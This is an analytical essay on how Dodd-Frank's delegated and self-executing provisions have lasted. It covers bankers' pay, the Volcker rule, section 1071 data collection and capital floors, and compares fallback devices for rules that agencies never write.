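An agency's leadership and workload also affect how quickly it writes rules. Dodd-Frank gave the CFTC and the SEC very similar tasks in the derivatives market. The CFTC was to regulate most swaps, and the SEC "security-based" swaps, such as those that pay out if a particular company defaults. By July 2013 the CFTC had most of its rules in place, while about twenty of the SEC's swap rules were still proposals, including those on registering dealers. Swaps were the main project of the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, while the SEC was also writing rules on credit ratings, hedge fund advisers, mine safety disclosures and executive pay. Drafters cannot choose an agency's next chairman, but they can count how many rules a bill requires from each agency. In Dodd-Frank, about two-thirds of the mandatory provisions with deadlines fell due within a year of enactment.

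The agencies faced few consequences for missing those deadlines. Courts seldom enforce a rulemaking deadline unless the statute has its own enforcement mechanism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Upcoming Rules Pursuant to the Dodd-Frank Act* (2011).

### Bankers' incentive pay: section 956

Before the crisis, many banks paid large bonuses on each year's profits, and employees kept the money when the trades or loans behind those profits later lost far more. Section 956 orders financial regulators to write joint rules for institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The rules must require these institutions to disclose how they structure incentive pay, and must ban arrangements that encourage inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a serious loss. Congress gave the regulators nine months but did not say what counts as excessive,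 and no rule applies until they issue one.

Seven agencies published a proposal in the spring of 2011, close to the deadline. It would have made the largest institutions hold back at least half of their top executives' incentive pay for three years. In July 2013 the SEC still listed both parts of the section as proposals.

In 2016 the agencies, now six because Congress had abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, started again with a stricter version. Senior executives at the largest institutions would have waited four years for 60 percent of their incentive pay for a normal year, and in cases such as fraud the institution could have taken pay back for seven years after paying it. The agencies had not finished when a new administration, which wanted less financial regulation, took office in January 2017.

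In May 2024 the FDIC, the housing finance regulator and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed the 2016 text again. The Federal Reserve did not join them. The statute requires a joint rule, so the agencies that wanted one could not complete it alone, and their leaders changed with the administration in 2025. There appears to be no final rule as of October 2026, more than fifteen years after the deadline.

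Bank examiners do look at pay, under guidance that the banking agencies issued a month before Dodd-Frank became law. But such guidance is weaker than a rule, and the agencies issued it under powers they already had. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank has therefore restrained nobody's pay so far, although Congress, the courts and the voters have never openly rejected it.

### The Volcker rule

In section 619, the Volcker rule, Congress itself barred banks from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own short-term profit, and from owning more than a small share of a hedge fund or private equity fund. It allowed exceptions for useful activities and left five agencies to define their boundaries: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the SEC and the CFTC.

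The exception for market making was the hardest to define. A market maker buys bonds that clients want to sell and holds them until other clients want to buy, while a speculator buys the same bonds because the price may rise. The two trades can look identical when they are made, and the bank often has both motives. Copeland noted that the section required the banking agencies to write some of the rules jointly and other agencies to write theirs separately, so the five had to coordinate even where the law did not require a single text.

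The agencies settled the easier questions first. According to GAO's list, a rule on how long banks would have to comply was in effect by July 2011, before the agencies had proposed what complying would involve. They published that proposal in the autumn of 2011, about when the final rule was due, and adopted the final rule in December 2013. Wilmarth, writing a few months before its adoption, used the delay as a main example of the industry's power. The ban still had some effect before the rule was final. Several large banks closed their separate proprietary trading desks within about a year of enactment, because the statute made clear that these desks would have to close whatever the details of the rule.

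The 2013 Volcker rule presumed that a position the bank held for less than sixty days was proprietary, and it required large trading banks to keep detailed compliance records. Banks complained that they could not tell which trades were legal. In 2018 Congress exempted most small banks, and the agencies proposed changes to the rule. GlobalCapital's *Fed seeks to boost market making with Volcker rule overhaul* reported that the changes would free banks to do more underwriting and market making. To loosen the rule, the agencies also wanted to replace a vague test of the trader's intent with an accounting test. But bankers pointed out that the new test could also cover the safe securities that banks hold in case they need cash, according to *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch*, so the change could have made the rule stricter.

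The final 2019 version of the Volcker rule dropped the accounting test and the sixty-day presumption against banks. It kept the full compliance program only for banks with more than $20 billion in trading assets, a threshold also given in GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime*. In 2020 the agencies loosened the limits on investing in funds. The ban itself is still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Volcker Rule* (2026), an online guide last updated in May.

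The Volcker rule has partly lasted. The agencies could not repeal the ban because it is in the statute, but they could change what falls under it. Requiring five agencies to agree delayed the rule more than it protected it. The agencies took more than two years between the first proposal and the first final rule, but about sixteen months to loosen it once their leaders broadly agreed on the direction. Some of the changes may have been improvements, if the 2013 version discouraged ordinary market making.

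### Small-business lending data: section 1071

Section 1071 has taken even longer. It requires lenders to collect data on credit applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities, and to send the data to the consumer bureau. Congress wanted the data to help enforce fair lending laws and to show where businesses lack credit, according to the bureau's page on the rule, *Small business lending rulemaking*. The section lists items that lenders must record and lets the bureau add others, but it sets no deadline for the rule.

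In 2011 the bureau's general counsel told lenders that they did not have to collect anything until the bureau wrote its rule. The bureau then turned to mortgages and other subjects with firm deadlines. In 2019 a California advocacy group sued it for unreasonable delay, and the settlement set a court-supervised timetable for the work. The bureau issued the rule on March 30, 2023, more than twelve years after enactment.

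Trade groups sued almost at once. Congress voted to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act, and President Biden vetoed the resolution. The bureau twice postponed the compliance dates. The second postponement, finalized in October 2025, gave the largest lenders until July 2026, according to Reg Report's *CFPB finalizes delays in small-biz loan data collection rule* (2025). By then the bureau had new leaders, and in November 2025 they proposed to rewrite the rule.

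The revised rule, which the bureau published on May 1, 2026, is much narrower. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | At least 100 covered loans a year | At least 1,000 covered loans a year |
| "Small business" | Up to $5 million in yearly revenue | Up to $1 million |
| Merchant cash advances and farm loans | Covered | Excluded |
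| Items the bureau added to the statutory list | Pricing, reasons for denial and six others | Three of those eight |
| Monitoring for low response rates | Required | Dropped |

The bureau says that the higher lender threshold matters little because lenders above it make 92 to 93 percent of small-business loans, compared with 94 to 95 percent for lenders above the old threshold. These figures reflect only the change in which lenders must report, not the number of applications removed by the lower revenue limit and the product exclusions.

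The bureau kept the data points that the statute requires but dropped five of the eight it had added itself. Those five included the price of the loan and the reason for refusing it, two of the most useful facts for detecting discrimination. This is a small example, but it is a cleaner comparison than most because the same agency revised both kinds of item at the same time.

The bureau defends the new rule as a modest start, comparing it to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, whose reporting requirements grew over several decades. Starting small may well help the program survive. But Congress ordered some of the largest additions to mortgage reporting, in 1989 and in Dodd-Frank, so the new rule would probably also need help from Congress to grow.

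Lenders must begin collecting data on January 1, 2028 and reporting it in 2029, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. If those dates hold, the first reports will arrive nearly nineteen years after Congress ordered them. FBT Gibbons' *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule, Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders* notes that lenders who remain covered face largely the same basic duties as before.

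### Clearing, stress tests and capital surcharges

Delegation worked well elsewhere in the Act, probably best in the central clearing of swaps. Before the crisis, two firms usually made a swap privately, and each depended on the other to pay. AIG had sold so much protection this way that its failure would have spread losses to banks around the world. In central clearing, a clearing house becomes the counterparty to both sides. It collects margin, a deposit that it adjusts as prices move, so that one firm's default does not reach the other directly.

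Congress banned trading certain types of swaps without clearing them and let the CFTC choose the types. The CFTC made its first decisions in November 2012, covering common interest rate swaps and swaps on indexes of corporate debt. It phased in the requirement during 2013 and later added more currencies. In 2022 it updated the list when the market replaced LIBOR, the interest rate that most of the contracts had used. Congress could hardly have foreseen that change in 2010, and if the statute had listed the contracts, Congress would have had to amend it. Clearing houses and large dealers have since built their systems around the requirement, which gives them a reason to want it kept.

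The Federal Reserve's rules for the largest banks went beyond what Dodd-Frank required. The Act ordered the Fed to run yearly stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and to publish a summary of the results. It didn't require a bank with poor results to keep its profits. The Fed added that consequence by requiring large banks to submit capital plans and refusing to allow payouts to shareholders when a plan was inadequate, as it did with Citigroup in 2014. Since 2020 it has used the test results to set part of each large bank's capital requirement.

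The Act also told the Fed to set stricter capital standards for large firms, without giving a number. In 2015 the Fed adopted a surcharge for the eight most important American banks, and for most of them it is higher than the international agreement requires. Large banks now hold more than twice as much capital as before the crisis, about $1 trillion more, according to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026). Dodd-Frank contributed to this increase, as did the Basel agreements and the Fed's older powers. Like the CFTC's clearing decisions, the Fed's rules came from a single agency that did not need another regulator's consent.

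A regulator that sets requirements above the minimum can later lower them back to it. On March 19, 2026, the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC proposed to rewrite most of their capital rules. The Fed alone issued the surcharge proposal, Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* notes. It would update the formula for inflation and economic growth and could lower capital at the eight banks by 3.8 percent. Together, the proposals would reduce the highest-quality capital by up to 4.8 percent at the largest banks and 5.2 percent at regional ones, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The Fed is also recalibrating its stress test models, Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* reports.

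These are modest cuts to a requirement that has more than doubled. *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, the agencies' announcement on EIN Presswire, says that capital would stay substantially higher than before the crisis. A formula with fixed dollar amounts tightens automatically as the economy grows, so part of the change may be a fair correction. The comment period closed on June 18, 2026. So far the capital rules have lasted better than the Volcker rule's details, but the Fed could cut the surcharge much further without asking Congress.

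### Signs that a delegated mandate is failing

Some warnings appear years before anyone can say that a mandate has failed. In these histories and counts, the most useful are the following.

- The agency moves the rule to "long-term actions" in the Unified Agenda, the list of planned rules that the government publishes twice a year. This means that the agency does not expect to act within twelve months. The list is only a rough guide, because agencies face no penalty for departing from it.
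- The deadline passes and the agency has not even published a proposal. In July 2014 regulators had proposed nothing for 42 of their 127 overdue rules, and two years later 32 overdue rules still had no proposal. An agency that is late with a final rule has at least done most of the drafting.
- The agencies propose the rule again instead of finishing it. A second proposal may be better than the first, but it requires a new round of comments and can easily run past the next election.
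- One of the agencies that must sign a joint rule stays out, as the Fed did on bankers' pay in 2024.
- Compliance dates keep moving while the rule stays on the books. Each delay looks minor and may have a good reason, such as a pending lawsuit, but no lender has yet had to file a report under section 1071.
- The rule's supporters start suing the agency. In *RISE Economy v. Vought*, plaintiffs tried to make the consumer bureau carry out its own 2023 rule. A federal court dismissed the case on May 15, 2026, two weeks after the bureau had replaced that rule, while three industry lawsuits against it were still open.

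## Writing rules that bind without a regulator

Congress can avoid a stalled rulemaking by making a provision self-executing. Several Dodd-Frank provisions seem to work this way, but they have fared very differently. Congress repealed most of one before it took full effect, and SEC staff set another aside the day after the president signed the Act.

### What the text has to contain

A provision binds without any agency rule only if the statute supplies five things:

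1. **A duty-holder.** Firms must be able to tell from the text whether it covers them.
2. **A complete duty.** They must also be able to tell what to do, or what to stop doing.
3. **A date.**
4. **A penalty,** either in the provision itself or in the older law that it amends.
5. **Someone entitled to enforce it,** such as a regulator, a state attorney general or an injured investor.

Dodd-Frank's "Hotel California" provision, as the Congressional Research Service calls it, is a good example of how to define who a rule binds. It stops most large firms from escaping Federal Reserve supervision by giving up their bank charters. It covers companies that owned banks and had at least $50 billion in assets at the start of 2010, and that had taken federal rescue money, facts a firm can't change by reorganizing.

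A gap in any of the five can be hard to see because it is often in a definition. Section 716 denied federal assistance to any "swaps entity", but defined the term as a dealer or other large participant "registered under" the commodities or securities laws. Dealers could not register until the CFTC had written rules on who counted as a dealer and how to register. They began registering at the end of 2012. If the CFTC had been as slow as some other agencies, the ban would have applied to nobody when it took effect.

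Section 171, which sets a minimum for bank capital, has a similar gap. It defines the minimum as the requirements for ordinary banks "as established by the appropriate Federal banking agencies", so the agencies choose the number that is supposed to restrain them. A drafter can find many of these gaps by searching a bill for terms such as "registered", "appropriate", "as defined" and "as established", and asking what each would mean if the agency did nothing.

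The table compares four provisions that look self-executing.

| Provision | Key words | Binding from | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 171, bank capital | "shall not be less than" the general requirements | July 2010; main rule in June 2011 | In force, but regulators proposed in 2026 to drop the calculation that applies it |
| Section 716, swaps | "no Federal assistance may be provided" | July 2013, with extensions to July 2015 | Congress repealed most of it in December 2014 |
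| Section 939G, credit ratings | an SEC exemption "shall have no force or effect" | July 22, 2010 | SEC staff neutralized it the same day |
| Section 335, deposit insurance | "$250,000" | July 2010 | Unchanged |

### Section 171: a floor under bank capital

Before 2010, regulators could let the largest banks estimate risk with their own models and so hold less capital than a small bank would need for the same loans. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, told the Senate that this made no sense. Her amendment passed by unanimous consent and became section 171. The Basel accords couldn't provide the same protection because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Prudential Regulatory Framework for U.S. Banks*, they are not treaties and each country can modify them.

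The section sets two floors. A large bank's requirements may not be lower than those that apply generally to insured banks, and they may not be "quantitatively lower" than the general requirements in force on July 21, 2010. Suppose a large bank has $40 billion in mortgages and $60 billion in business loans, and must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The general weights below are the current ones for ordinary loans of these types, and the model's weights are invented.

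| | General weights | Bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, $40 billion | 50% = $20 billion | 25% = $10 billion |
| Business loans, $60 billion | 100% = $60 billion | 65% = $39 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | $80 billion | $49 billion |
| Capital required at 8% | $6.4 billion | $3.9 billion |

Without section 171, regulators could let the bank hold $3.9 billion. The general floor raises that to $6.4 billion. But if regulators later gave every bank the lower weights, the general floor would also fall to $3.9 billion, and only the 2010 floor could keep the requirement higher.

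Section 171 requires the agencies to establish these minimums, so it binds regulators more directly than banks. The agencies implemented the floor for the largest banks through a final rule in June 2011. The RPC bulletin *Reg Spotlight June 21, 2011* (2011) objected that the rule would leave banks less capital to lend and make them less competitive abroad.

One part of section 171 took effect faster. Bank holding companies had been counting trust preferred securities, a cross between debt and shares, toward their best-quality capital, and the law firm Pillsbury told clients that the amendment would end this. The section applies retroactively to securities issued on or after May 19, 2010, two months before the president signed the Act, which left no time for a last-minute rush to issue them. The deductions for older securities phased in over three years from January 2013, and holding companies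 with less than $15 billion in assets could keep counting theirs.

The floor soon caused a problem that few people seem to have intended. The Federal Reserve supervised some insurance groups because they owned a savings bank or because the oversight council had designated them. Section 171 required minimums "on a consolidated basis", which meant applying bank capital rules to the whole group, including its insurance business. The Fed agreed that insurance was different but repeatedly suggested that it had no authority to treat it differently. Senator Collins thought it did. In December 2014 Congress settled the matter with a short law under which regulators "shall not be required to include" state-regulated insurance activities. An agency could have corrected its own rule sooner, but the episode also shows that the Fed took the text seriously.

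It did so again in 2020, when banks' balance sheets swelled during the pandemic. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Randal Quarles, asked Congress to loosen section 171, but Congress didn't. The change would have let regulators relax a leverage requirement, which sets minimum capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights.

In 2025 the agencies proposed to relax a leverage requirement that applies only to the largest banks. They said that the ordinary leverage requirement would still be the tighter constraint for about half of those banks' insured subsidiaries, and that changing it would "implicate" section 171. A bank trade group replied that the agencies could lawfully cut the ordinary requirement from 4 to 3 percent, because the best-rated banks had faced only 3 percent in July 2010. So section 171 did limit the 2025 proposal, or at least made the agencies more cautious.

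Its effect on the March 2026 proposals is harder to find. Large banks currently calculate their requirements under two methods, the general one, called the standardized approach, and one that uses their own models, and must meet whichever requirement is stricter. The proposals would replace both with a single new method for the largest banks, and the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) confirms that the standardized approach would no longer apply to them. Other banks could choose the new method. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the change as an end to "parallel calculations". Those calculations also put the general floor into practice.

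In a comment letter (Kress, 2026), the law professor Jeremy Kress and several co-signers objected that the proposals never mention section 171. They noted that the agencies' own figures give the biggest banks $7.768 trillion in risk-weighted assets under the new method, compared with $7.776 trillion if the new standardized approach remained as a floor. At 8 percent, that $8 billion gap amounts to about $640 million in capital for all the biggest banks together, which is tiny for them. The letter's stronger point is that without the second calculation, banks could rearrange their assets to suit the new method, and the gap could widen in later years.

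The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has offered a defense that the agencies did not. It argued that if any bank may choose the new method, then that method is itself "generally applicable", and the floor is whichever of the two methods' requirements is lower. Kress answers that only nine banks would have to use the new method and that the agencies expect few small banks to opt in. He adds that Congress defined the general leverage requirements as the "minimum ratios" but left out "minimum" when it defined the risk-based ones, which suggests that every general risk-based requirement serves as a floor, including the stricter one. The opt-in argument would also let regulators remove any floor by offering small banks a lenient method that nobody expected them to use.

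The two sides also disagree about the 2010 floor. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group with members from finance, law and universities, believes that section 171 "would not impose any binding constraint" on the proposals. In 2010 an adequately capitalized bank needed total capital of 8 percent and Tier 1 capital, the better-quality part, of 4 percent. The proposals leave the present minimums at 8 and 6 percent. But the amount of capital required also depends on the risk weights. Qualifying mortgages had a weight of at least 50 percent in 2010, and the new standardized approach would lower it to 25 percent for some. The total capital required for such a $100,000 mortgage would fall from $4,000 to $2,000, even with the ratio still at 8 percent. The statutory text, in PolicyRisk's *§5371 Leverage and Risk-based Capital Requirements*, includes risk-weighted assets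 as well as the ratio in its definition of the requirements, which favors Kress's reading. He admits that outsiders can't tell whether the total falls below the 2010 level, because the agencies haven't published that comparison.

Other lawyers think the redraft can comply, according to *Can US regulators keep Collins happy with one capital stack?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The article also reported a warning that regulators might need to explain themselves to lawmakers. Section 171 may have influenced the design, since Sullivan & Cromwell thought the opt-in was meant to satisfy it, but the section doesn't seem to have affected how much capital the agencies proposed to require.

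Section 171 is difficult to enforce, partly because it gives no one an express right to sue the agencies for setting capital too low. A challenger would have to sue under general administrative law and show an injury, which the depositors and taxpayers protected by the floor would struggle to show. A smaller bank that competes with the largest banks might have a better case.

### Section 716: repeal in a spending bill

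Section 716 was meant to move the riskier swaps out of insured banks. A bank that dealt in them would lose access to Federal Reserve lending and deposit insurance support, so it would have to move them to a separately funded affiliate. It could keep swaps that hedged its own risks and swaps based on interest rates and currencies, which made up most of the market. Those it had to move included most swaps based on shares and commodities, as well as credit default swaps that did not go through a clearing house.

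Congress gave these exceptions to insured banks and mistakenly left out foreign banks' American branches, most of which have no deposit insurance. The Fed corrected this with a rule in June 2013, weeks before the section took effect. Congress had also ordered regulators to allow banks up to 24 months to comply, and the regulators gave the big dealers until July 2015.

By then Congress had removed most of the section. In May 2013 the *New York Times* reported, citing emails between lobbyists and congressional staff, that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to narrow section 716. Lawmakers had copied two important paragraphs almost word for word. The House passed the bill that October by 292 votes to 122, but the Senate never took it up. In December 2014 nearly the same language appeared in a $1.1 trillion spending bill that Congress needed to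 pass to keep the government open. The House approved it by 219 to 206, and the president signed it on December 16. Since then, section 716 has covered only certain swaps based on asset-backed securities.

There is therefore good evidence that a bank drafted much of the repeal, but this doesn't show that the repeal was wrong, because section 716 also had critics outside the industry. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, doubted that moving swaps to another part of the same company made it safer, and seventy House Democrats voted for the 2013 bill. But the Senate had not voted separately on the change, and senators who disliked it could stop it only by voting against the whole budget.

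### Section 939G: a duty that firms could refuse

The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2010 that rating agencies' triple-A ratings of "toxic" mortgage bonds had set the stage for the panic. Section 939G was meant to make the agencies answerable to investors for such ratings. When a company offers bonds to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. Any expert quoted in the statement, such as an auditor, must consent in writing, and investors can sue the expert if the quoted part is misleading. An SEC rule had exempted the main rating agencies from both the consent requirement and the liability since the early 1980s. Section 939G cancelled that exemption in one sentence, with no transition period.

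The provision relied on existing securities law for the penalty and for investors' right to sue, and no regulator had to write any rules. But the liability applied only to rating agencies that consented, and Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all refused.

Issuers couldn't simply leave the ratings out, because another SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of car loans or other debts, to disclose the ratings on which a sale depended. Sellers couldn't include those ratings without consent, so new public offerings stopped. Ford's finance company, which funded many of its car loans this way, asked the SEC for help. On July 22, 2010, the day section 939G took effect, SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend action against issuers that omitted the ratings. The letter was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

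Section 939G still appears to be law. The rating agencies avoid the liability by never consenting, and issuers avoid the disclosure rule by relying on the letter. Congress changed one of two connected rules and left the other in place. It could probably have prevented the market freeze by delaying the start of Section 939G and ordering the SEC to repeal the disclosure rule first. The agencies could still have avoided liability by withholding consent. To prevent that, Congress would have had to attach the liability to publishing a rating for a public offering, whether or not the agency agreed to be quoted.

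### The $250,000 deposit limit

In October 2008 Congress temporarily raised the deposit-insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank, and Dodd-Frank made the increase permanent. Dodd-Frank also applied the higher limit to depositors at banks that had failed in 2008 before the temporary increase. Depositors had this protection before the FDIC updated its regulations. Dodd-Frank also raised the maximum cash advance for customers of failed brokerages from $100,000 to $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service, and both limits still apply.

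The deposit insurance limit has been easy to keep. It needs no interpretation, and an agency with its own staff and fund was already paying claims. Households and small businesses have arranged their savings around it. Banks pay for the insurance, but it helps them attract deposits, so they have little reason to oppose the limit.

Even so, the limit protects roughly a third less in real terms than it did in 2010, because prices have risen by about half. The statute lets the FDIC and the credit union regulator raise it for inflation, but they never have. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the government used emergency powers to protect every deposit at both banks, however large. The limit still guarantees depositors a minimum, but it has not kept the government from covering more.

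### "Engaged principally": the 1933 separation

The Glass-Steagall Act has the longest record of any of these laws. It flatly barred banks from underwriting most securities and barred securities firms from taking deposits. Section 20 set a softer, vaguer limit on affiliates, prohibiting a bank from being affiliated with a firm "engaged principally" in the securities business.

Congress never defined "principally". For half a century this hardly mattered, because the large banks avoided business that might breach the limit. In the 1980s their corporate customers began to borrow by selling securities instead of taking out loans, and the banks wanted to follow them into the securities business. In 1987 the Federal Reserve's Board let Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust own affiliates that underwrote certain securities the banks themselves could not, as long as this business brought in no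 more than 5 percent of an affiliate's revenue. The Board's chairman, Paul Volcker, dissented. A federal appeals court upheld the Board's reading the next year. The Board raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and to 25 percent from early 1997.

The limit was also looser than it looks from the percentages alone. Banks had always been free to deal in government bonds, so revenue from them counted toward an affiliate's total revenue but not toward the share that was capped. An affiliate that earned $950 million from government bonds could earn $50 million from otherwise forbidden underwriting under the 5 percent limit, and about $317 million under the 25 percent limit. A bank could raise its allowance by moving more government bond trading into the affiliate.

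Congress repealed section 20 in November 1999. By then Citicorp had already merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large securities firm, and was counting on a change in the law to keep the merged company together. The flat prohibitions remain in force. Firms have partly worked around them by offering savers money market funds, which are close to bank deposits. But regulators could not weaken the prohibitions by allowing a percentage of the banned activity, because the text contains no word like "principally" for them to interpret.

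### What the survivors have in common

The deposit limit survived because it was exact, an existing agency already carried it out, and millions of people relied on it. Precision alone wasn't enough. Section 939G was just as exact, but it depended on the cooperation of the firms it was meant to discipline. Section 716 was fairly precise too, but it threatened a profitable business at a few very large banks. Congress repealed most of it before those banks had finished reorganizing, when no one had yet built anything that relied on it. Section 171 lies in between. Smaller banks have a competitive interest in keeping it, but its key term depends on rules that regulators write.

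Removing statutory text takes a new law, which helps it last, but such laws are less rare than people often assume. The need for a new law protected section 171 in 2020, when the Fed wanted relief that only Congress could give, and section 716 for a year, while the Senate ignored the House bill. But PolicyRisk lists four laws that have amended section 171 since 2010, two of them in December 2014. A separate 2018 provision lets many banks with under $10 billion in assets meet a simple leverage ratio and be "considered to have met" the risk-based requirements. Most of these changes were narrow and had support in both parties. Congress undid section 716 differently, through a few paragraphs in a budget it had to pass within days.

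Another weakness in the argument is that the need for a new law protects a provision only from people who have to change its words to get what they want. SEC staff neutralized section 939G with a letter, and the Federal Reserve loosened the 1933 separation for twelve years without changing its text. Congress can make such changes less likely by writing numbers and flat prohibitions into the law, and by giving someone other than the regulator the right to enforce them.

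## Providing for the rule that is never written

A drafter who has to delegate can still decide what happens if the agency never writes the rule. Section 956, on bankers' pay, sets no consequence, and firms have had no rule to follow for sixteen years. The table lists the main alternatives from weakest to strongest.

| Device | If the agency is late | Cost to the agency | Cost to industry | Cost to the public |
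|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare deadline | Nothing automatic | Criticism, hurried work | Uncertainty | No protection until the rule arrives |
| Duty to report delay | It must explain itself to Congress | Staff time, embarrassment | Uncertainty | The same wait, with some warning |
| Right to sue | A court may set a new date | Legal work, staff taken off other rules | Uncertainty, then a hurried rule | Someone must pay for a long lawsuit |
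| Proposal becomes final | The draft binds firms | It must publish a draft it can live with | Any mistakes in the draft | A rule on time, mistakes included |
| Statutory rule applies | The text in the Act binds firms | Loss of control, neglect of other work | A blunt rule, perhaps at short notice | Protection on time, perhaps at higher prices |

Dodd-Frank has a small example of a duty to report. The Treasury secretary had to choose the day on which the consumer bureau would receive its powers. He could choose a date more than twelve months after enactment only by sending Congress a written explanation, and the limit was eighteen months, according to the Congressional Research Service. He chose July 21, 2011, exactly at twelve months.

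### What a bare deadline achieves

The best-known study of the subject, Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), compared how long rulemakings took with and without a deadline, using the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules. About 8 percent of the rulemakings had a statutory deadline. As Wu summarizes the results in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025), deadlines sped up rulemaking by around 100 days on average, though the effect was modest at many agencies. Agencies still finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for actions they classed as significant.

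These averages probably understate the delay, because they can include only actions that agencies eventually completed. A rule that is never issued, which *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* treats as the extreme form of non-compliance, has no completion date. The 100 days, however, may overstate the effect of deadlines. According to *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed from 1995 to 2014, Congress sets more rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The agency is more likely to want the rule anyway at such times.

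*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) used the same government list for 1995 to 2014. Agencies met between 46 and 51 percent of their statutory deadlines, depending on which ones were counted, and missed more than 1,400. They met nearly 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set. Part of that gap may exist because agencies often negotiate court schedules and are unlikely to agree to dates they expect to miss.

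Faster work can also be worse. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* describes research in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed drugs faster under deadlines but was more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected. In another study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced better analyses of its rules when it had more time.

### Taking a late agency to court

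The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a delay ask a court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The court can do so only if a statute requires the action. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* gives the example of plaintiffs who wanted a federal plan to protect river herring but lost because the relevant statute provided that the government "may" write one.

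If Congress has set no deadline, most courts weigh the length of the delay, the harm it does and the agency's other priorities, and they usually side with the agency. If the agency has missed a statutory deadline, some courts automatically order it to act, while others still weigh the same factors. A deadline is worth including even if the agency is likely to miss it, because it makes a lawsuit over the delay much easier to win.

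But winning such a suit may not achieve much. A court can order an agency to write a rule but can't dictate its content. A late rule is still valid, so the remedy is in essence another deadline, as the Congressional Research Service (2013) put it. Judges can hold officials in contempt for disobeying, but Wu notes that they very rarely punish anyone. A judge also sees one late rule at a time and cannot easily tell what else the agency will neglect in order to finish it. Gavoor and Platt (2025) complain in *Agency Delay and the Courts* that courts have blurred the legal grounds for such suits and left the remedies ineffective. In the suit over section 1071, nearly four years passed between the complaint and the small-business lending rule.

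### The 1984 ban on burying hazardous waste

In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress used a fallback provision against the EPA, which many members of Congress distrusted. The law banned the land disposal of hazardous wastes, one group at a time, on fixed dates. If the EPA had set a treatment standard for a waste by its date, firms could treat the waste to that standard and bury what was left. Otherwise, they could not bury it at all.

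| Wastes | Deadline | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Issued standards the day before |
| Liquids with cyanides, metals or PCBs, and some acids | July 8, 1987 | Issued its rule that day |
| First third of the remaining list | August 8, 1988 | Set standards for some, left others to a milder fallback |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | The same |
| Final third, and any left over | May 8, 1990 | Announced the last standards that day |
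| Wastes listed after the Act | Six months after listing, with no automatic ban | Missed the deadline and finished a backlog in 1998 |

The last row makes this case unusually informative because one agency had the same kind of task under the same statute, with a fallback for some wastes and only a deadline for others. The EPA finished its rules right on the deadline for wastes that would otherwise be banned. It missed the six-month deadline for newly listed wastes, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The EPA then agreed to a court-supervised schedule and carried it out in four phases, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The comparison is imperfect because six months is very little time to write a technical standard, while the agency had five and a half years for the last of the older wastes.

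Congress also let the EPA postpone the ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste. When it issued the last standards in May 1990, the EPA required compliance by August for most wastes and gave those without enough treatment capacity until May 1992. Without the option to postpone, the ban could have stopped factories that had no lawful place to send their waste, and Congress would have been under pressure to suspend it.

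### Food labels: a proposal that becomes final

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the FDA 24 months to write final rules for food labels. If the agency missed the deadline, its proposed rules would count as final. Congress therefore didn't have to write a technical rule itself, and the agency had good reason to draft its proposal carefully.

Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the provision pushed the FDA to settle the main questions. It also gave officials who wanted to overhaul food labels more leverage against the food industry and skeptics elsewhere in the executive branch, because delaying the final rule would have put the proposal into effect. The final rules appeared in January 1993, about two months late, so under the Act the proposals counted as final rules in the meantime.

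This device fails if the agency never publishes a proposal, because there is then nothing to become final, so the drafter needs to write a fallback rule into the statute. An agency that dislikes the reform could also publish a weak proposal and let it become final by missing the deadline.

### The mortgage rules of January 2013

The fallback for the mortgage reforms in Title XIV of Dodd-Frank was due to apply from January 21, 2013, 18 months after the consumer bureau received its powers. The title's most important duty would require lenders to make a "reasonable and good faith determination", from verified information, that a borrower could repay. Lenders could presume that they had complied if the loan was a "qualified mortgage", a safer type that the Act described.

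The text did not settle how much debt such a borrower could carry, or whether a borrower could challenge the presumption in court. A lender who guessed wrong would owe damages, and the borrower could raise the violation years later as a defense against foreclosure. Much of the fallback's severity for lenders came from this uncertainty.

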